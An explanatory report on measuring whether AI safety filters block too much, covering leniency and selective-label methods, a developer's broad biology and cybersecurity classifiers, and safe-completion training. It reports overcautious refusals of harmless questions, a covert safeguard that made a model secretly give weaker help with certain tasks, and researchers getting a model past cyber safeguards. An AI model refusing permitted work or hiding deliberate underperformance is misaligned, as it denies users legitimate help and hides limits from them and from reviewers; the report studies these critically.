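|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| Went badly | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike, apart from chance. If the lenient reviewer allows everything the strict one would, the difference in their results comes entirely from the 200 extra cases. Of these, 12 (6%) went badly. As with the earlier 6% risk, allowing them is worthwhile if the harm from a bad case is less than about 16 times the benefit from a good one. Using the lenient reviewer's overall failure rate of 3% would have understated the risk of the extra cases by half.

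Economists call this a leniency design and have applied it to decisions about bail, patents, foster care and loans. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out the requirements. Cases must be assigned to reviewers at random, or nearly so. The US patent office, for example, first sorts applications by technology, so comparisons make sense only between examiners in the same specialist group. Reviewers must also affect outcomes only through their decisions. If lenient patent examiners also gave firms useful advice, the extra patents would look more valuable than they were.

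The simple subtraction also works only if the lenient reviewer would allow everything the strict one would, which is often doubtful. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* considers judges who observe and interpret evidence differently, so that each may accept cases the other rejects. Suppose the strict reviewer allows 50 cases per 1,000 that the lenient one would reject. For the totals in the table to stay the same, the lenient reviewer must then allow 250 that the strict one would reject. The failure rate among those 250 could be anywhere from 4.8% to 9.6%, depending on how many of the strict reviewer's 12 failures were among the 50.

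Sometimes the problem is visible in the data. If only 1% of the lenient reviewer's 800 cases had gone badly, there would be 8 failures compared with the strict reviewer's 12, so the failure rate for the extra cases would be −2%, which is impossible. The lenient reviewer must then be choosing differently, perhaps with more skill. Smaller differences in skill can distort the estimate without producing an impossible number. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes a weaker assumption, under which only judges who share certain recorded characteristics have to agree in this way.

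Reviewers with few cases also cause a statistical problem. If a reviewer has handled only five cases, the decision on one of them changes that reviewer's measured approval rate by 20 percentage points. The rate then partly reflects the merits of the case under study, which random assignment was supposed to rule out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend leaving each case out when measuring its reviewer's leniency.

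Even a perfect comparison covers only cases on which the reviewers disagree. The table does not show what would have happened in the 200 cases that the lenient reviewer rejected. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves that an exact answer for all cases needs a strong extra assumption about information that reviewers use but do not record. The assumption holds, for example, if all reviewers give that information the same weight and add it to whatever else they consider.

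Without that assumption, comparing reviewers can still narrow the worst-case range. Suppose two reviewers each allow 60 of 100 similar cases. One has 59 successes and 1 failure, so the success rate of allowing everyone is between 59% and 99%. The other has 40 successes and 20 failures, so the rate is between 40% and 80%. The true rate must fall within both ranges, so it is between 59% and 80%. In a test on loan data with ten simulated loan officers, a classifier trained on such ranges was more accurate than one trained on exact estimates, even when the extra assumption held. This is probably because the exact method divides one uncertain estimate by another.

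The same paper describes earlier work that assumed the outcome would have been bad whenever reviewers unanimously rejected a behaviour. If the reviewers all share a mistaken fear, their rejections then count as evidence that the fear is correct.

### Testing whether a rule can be beaten

Researchers can sometimes show that a rule is too strict without knowing the outcomes of the behaviour it excludes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another rule would be better whatever those outcomes were. They fill in each missing outcome with the value most favourable to the current rule. If another rule still does better, it would also do better with any other values.

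Suppose an algorithm would reject every case of a certain type. Human reviewers used to allow 60 in every 100 of these cases, and 55 of those went well. The method assumes that the 40 cases they rejected would all have gone badly. Under that assumption, rejecting the type is right in 45 cases and wrong in 55, so allowing it would produce fewer errors. But if the reviewers had allowed only 40 cases, of which 38 went well, rejection could have been right in as many as 62. The method could not show that rejecting the type was a mistake, even though 95% of the observed cases went well.

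The full method compares rules by their accuracy for each of two groups and by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A result is on the frontier if no other rule can improve on one of these measures without doing worse on another. When the current rule fails the test, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

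The proof requires both good and bad observed outcomes for every type of case, so it doesn't cover types that reviewers always rejected. It also treats false rejections and false acceptances as equally serious, which suits few safety rules. The October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data.

### Interviewing uncertain candidates

Where mistakes do little harm, admitting some uncertain cases may be better than arguing about their likely outcomes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their written applications, so the company never found out how they would have done in an interview. About one in ten interviews led to a hire.

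The researchers trained two algorithms on interview results from 2016 and 2017. Each algorithm then selected as many applicants from the next 16 months as the recruiters had. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants unlike those already interviewed.

| Who chose the interviewees | Interviews leading to a hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
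|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm using predictions only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The figures of 32% and 27% are estimates, because recruiters had rejected many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues reweighted the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method divides by an applicant's estimated chance of being picked by a recruiter, so they checked that the chance was above zero for every applicant the algorithms chose.

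Reweighting would still mislead if recruiters had spotted good candidates from details missing in the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The strict recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to be hired than the lenient recruiters', which suggests that recruiters were not using such details to pick better candidates. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those the algorithms rated highly did better than the rest.

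Most of the improvement over the recruiters came from better prediction, since the algorithm did at least as well without the bonus. The bonus brought in people whom the algorithm would otherwise have passed over, but it led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. The study does not show that the information gained from these people later made up for the lost hires.

The study was not a live trial, so the algorithm could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from just those five. The measure of success also depends on the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased, and performance ratings were available for only 296 people in the training data.

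Still, the case for interviewing uncertain candidates is strong here, because a disappointing interview takes only some staff time and the company can turn the candidate down afterwards.

### Watching what happens after a rejection

Occasionally, the outcome occurs even if the rule excludes the case. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, describes an automated trading system that rejects most of the cryptocurrency tokens it considers. A rejected token still has a market price, so a separate program can keep recording it. Over nine days in April 2026, the system made 2,997 rejections involving 457 tokens, and Kamat matched 48.55% of the rejections to later prices.

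The missing half was not a random sample, since coverage ranged from 33% to 72% depending on which of the seven filters had rejected the token. According to a correction in October 2026, the program started recording almost a day late and stopped following one rejection when the system rejected the same token again. The study reports how often later prices were available, not whether the rejections were right.

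A token's later price is also an imperfect measure of the profit the system would have made, because buying the token can push up its price and the system might not have been able to sell when it wanted to. The difference may be minor for small trades, but someone would have to estimate it separately.

Few other fields have anything like a market price to observe, because in bail, lending and hiring, rejecting someone prevents the outcome that would need to be measured. A rejected borrower may get a loan elsewhere, but its terms could differ. If a language model refuses a question, another model may answer it, but that answer shows only what an answer would contain, not what the person did with it.

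### What the methods could show about a safety rule

If two AI safety filters use the same risk score but one has a higher cut-off for blocking, the looser filter allows everything the stricter one does. The assumption that was doubtful for human reviewers therefore holds automatically. The developer can also run both filters on every past request, as D'Amour notes of AI systems generally, and list exactly which requests only the looser one allows. It is still hard to find out whether an answer led to harm, because the harm usually happens outside the conversation.

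| Method | What it could show about a safety filter | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The average result of allowing a type of request | The filter sometimes allowed that type |
| Worst-case bounds | Whether a small relaxation is acceptable even if every new case goes badly | A bearable worst case |
| Reviewer comparison | The harm rate among requests that only a looser filter allows | Both filters in use on comparable requests |
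| Frontier test | That blocking a type of request causes more errors than allowing it | Observed good and bad outcomes for that type |
| Admitting uncertain cases | Whether a doubtful type is worth allowing | Bearable failures |
| Follow-up after rejection | What happened without the system's help | An outcome that occurs anyway |

Most of these methods fail when harm is rare but catastrophic. The worst-case range is the first to become useless. In the example with 600 allowed cases, if each success is worth 1, each observed failure is worth 0, and a rejected case could do harm of 1,000, then the average value of allowing everyone lies between about −399 and 0.94 per case. Assuming a limit on how fast risk changes helps little. If the risk is zero at the cut-off but could rise by one percentage point per point of score, the developer could clear only cases within a tenth of a point of the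 cut-off, because the highest acceptable risk at this ratio of harm to benefit is about 0.1%.

Comparing filters is difficult because disasters are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 extra cases without a disaster. If one request in five is an extra case, as with the lenient reviewer, the looser filter has to handle about 15,000 requests. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the risk must be below one in a million, and showing that takes about 15 million requests. The comparison also uses only trials that someone has already run, so it can show that the looser filter is dangerous only after a disaster has happened.

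The frontier test fails for a related reason, because it depends on observed bad outcomes and gives a disaster no more weight than a needless refusal. Following up rejections doesn't help much either, because a misused answer may cause harm months later, and nobody may trace the harm back to the answer. Measuring an earlier step toward harm can provide more useful evidence. For example, the isolated-network experiment measured how much a demonstration of a software flaw helped an AI model build a working attack.

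## Narrowing filters and replacing refusals

A developer has to decide what a language model will block before anyone can see whether disasters follow. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked too much, releasing Claude Fable 5 with filters that stopped almost all biology requests. Over the next few months, it narrowed the filters to allow some of those requests.

### A launch with biology switched off

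Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had more safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback and reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions had none.

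Biologists were affected more than that average suggests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. In outside tests collected in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as wrong. The filter must therefore have stopped at least 37% of these questions.

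The gap between the two scores also shows the advantage of falling back to an older model over refusing. After a false alarm, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which makes a broader filter easier to justify. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold for blocking is about 0.1% with a refusal. It falls to about 0.01% with a fallback if the older model gives harmless users 90% of the benefit and is too weak to help anyone do harm. For a task that the older model can't do at all, the threshold stays at 0.1%.

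Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company started with such broad safeguards. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere, and the harm could be catastrophic. The purpose of a request is also hard to judge, because legitimate research can involve dangerous materials. Making some vaccines requires growing a live pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model for everything else in the meantime.

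The broad filter left biologists hardly worse off than a delay would have, because they would not have had the model in either case. Their complaint is stronger if the broad filter is compared with one that was precise from the start, but Anthropic had not yet built such a filter.

cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argued that Anthropic made strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and that the resulting regulation could hold back new therapies. Outsiders can't easily settle this, since detailed evidence of how a model helps with weapons research may be dangerous to publish. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

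### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included changing the prompt, adjusting a small part of the model's parameters, and steering vectors that push its internal activity in a chosen direction. No other model took over these requests, so users had no notice that the answer was unusual.

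Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it did not want to help the people most willing to break them. Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

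The change matters for correcting mistakes, because users can report only the blocks they can see. Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its filters, according to its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If a filter wrongly catches 1,000 requests, and one in 50 users who see a notice complains, Anthropic gets 20 reports. If the safeguard is hidden, those users see only a poor answer, which could equally be due to the model's limited ability. A researcher testing the model would likewise record the restriction as a lack of skill.

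Attackers can use the notices from visible blocks to find out where the boundary lies. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those about biology. This means legitimate users also pay for false alarms.

Even a visible block can be hard to interpret. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the answer did not show a switch between models, and testers had to search separate log entries to learn which model had produced it.

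### A stricter filter for code

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

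Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger had been small, because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new block did little to slow attackers, who could use another model, while programmers had to deal with more false alarms.

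Anthropic partly reversed this in September, when it released Fable 5.1. The new version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that the cybersecurity filters will intervene about 60% less often per session for Claude Code users. The baseline is Fable 5's previous filters, which the July classifier had already made stricter. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% fewer than at launch.

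### How Anthropic moved the biology boundary

Anthropic builds a safety margin into its classifiers by setting them to block some requests that are probably harmless. A dangerous request then has to look clearly safe to get through, and a trick that gets a request just past the boundary usually produces nothing harmful. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology. The classifier learns from written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

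Retraining a classifier can correct how it ranks requests by risk, which moving its cut-off can't. Suppose the classifier blocks anything with a risk score above 0.3, and it gives a question about a blood test 0.4 and a disguised request about a pathogen 0.35. Raising the cut-off to 0.45 would let both through. If retraining on better data lowers the first score to 0.1 and raises the second to 0.6, the original cut-off allows the blood test question and blocks the pathogen request.

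In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary under the company's revised rules. Many of the remaining ones may be unnecessary too. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 earlier fallbacks were justified, 50 of the 150 that remain are false alarms.

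The 85% figure does not measure safety, and Anthropic's announcement does not give the rate at which the new classifier misses harmful requests. The company's descriptions of the figure also differ. In August the company applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Anthropic corrected these errors within two months and without a dangerous trial, because the requests were plainly harmless. The same method could not clear requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, where a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may ask for the same thing. Fable 5 continued to pass those requests to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

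### What remains blocked

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The help page for the two previous versions advised against using them for professional biology research or drug development. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the filters on its public models block most cybersecurity work.

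The performance lost to these filters is concentrated in a few kinds of work, so it can look negligible on average. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For protein design, the same page gives a score for Mythos but none for Fable.

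A new model can also bring back exclusions that an older one had dropped. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models how a laboratory method removes human DNA from patients' samples so that microbes are easier to detect. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. According to a notice that Constantinides quotes from Opus 5.5, a more capable model has stronger safeguards.

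This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. Still, the refusal can't have provided much protection, because one of the two highest-rated answers came from an open-weight model and cost five cents.

### Changing who may ask

When a developer can't tell from the text of a request whether it is safe, it can check the person instead. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology filters but keeps the other safeguards. The company developed this access with the US government, had enrolled the first participants by September 2026 and has since expanded the programme. A similar scheme for cybersecurity has three levels of access.

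Suppose that one in 10,000 people who send a certain request intends harm, and that the harm would be 100,000 times the benefit. The developer should keep blocking the request, because the highest acceptable risk is about one in 100,000. If a check accepts 90% of legitimate users and 1% of malicious ones, the risk among those accepted falls to about one in 900,000, and the developer can allow the request from them. But if the malicious users are working scientists whom the check accepts as readily as anyone else, the risk is still one in 10,000.

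There is some reason to worry about this. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A credential is good evidence that someone can do the work but weaker evidence about what they intend, and a skilled person with bad intentions is more dangerous than an amateur.

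Verification also burdens honest users. They have to apply, and by default Anthropic stores what they send to Mythos for 30 days, although some customers are exempt. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove their work is legitimate, and Anthropic decides what counts as proof.

Approved users generate evidence about requests that the public filter blocks, but they are a selected group, like the job applicants whom recruiters chose to interview. Years of safe use by vetted laboratories could justify admitting more laboratories, but would provide little evidence about what would happen if anyone could make these requests.

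### Rewarding a partial answer

OpenAI tried to reduce refusals by changing what a model learns to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts with a failure of o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. When asked how to ignite a fireworks material from a distance, o3 gave a full technical answer, then refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. Its training had focused on how harmful the request seemed.

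Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One grader gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s

An answer can help by doing the task, or by explaining why the model won't do it and suggesting a safer alternative. The scores below are invented to illustrate this for an ambiguous request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
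|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General explanation and safety advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal without reasons | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A partial answer is therefore better than either a refusal or full instructions. OpenAI accordingly changed the test in its written policy from whether a request seeks advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not detailed instructions.

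The method can still exclude useful help. If the safety grader wrongly gives a harmless detail a score of zero, the reward is zero however much users need that detail, and the model learns to leave it out. This omission is harder for users to notice than a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, identical except that one had safe-completion training and the other had refusal training, and tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time.

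OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in general, so these improvements can't all be credited to the new training. Both models are now several generations old.

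The gains in helpfulness are weaker evidence about false refusals than they seem. In the controlled test, the largest gain, more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, was on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point while still withholding what the user asked for. The gains were small on harmless and dual-use prompts, where false refusals do harm.

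### The same task with a different purpose

A model that gives partial answers has to judge how much help is appropriate. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this judgement with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one.

They count a model as safe on a task only if it responds safely to all three versions. Suppose two models each give 6 unsafe answers to 30 prompts from ten tasks, so both have an average safety of 80%. A model whose unsafe answers all fall in two tasks is safe on the other eight, while one whose unsafe answers are spread over six tasks is safe on only four.

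Small changes in wording often changed whether a model answered safely. On average, a model answered all five wordings of an ambiguous request safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, its answers were safe for some wordings and unsafe for others. Judging the answer instead of the request was meant to prevent this inconsistency. When GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, gave unsafe detail in response to a request, it often correctly classified that request as needing a limited answer when asked about it separately.

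Keeping an answer general did not reliably make it safe either. Among answers that stayed on the risky topic but avoided practical detail, 58% were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Only 19% were unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task. For example, it might answer a question about getting into a locked account by explaining the official recovery process.

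These percentages do not prove that reframing causes the improvement, because models may reframe the easier requests and give general answers to the more dangerous ones. Also, one AI model wrote the prompts and another graded the answers. On ambiguous prompts, the grading model's harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a typical human grader.

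The usefulness of safe answers also varied with the wording of the request. Uppaal and colleagues scored usefulness from 0 to 1, and the gap between the most and least useful safe answers to the same request averaged 0.15. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.23. A legitimate user can therefore get noticeably less help because of how they phrased a question, even when the model never refuses.
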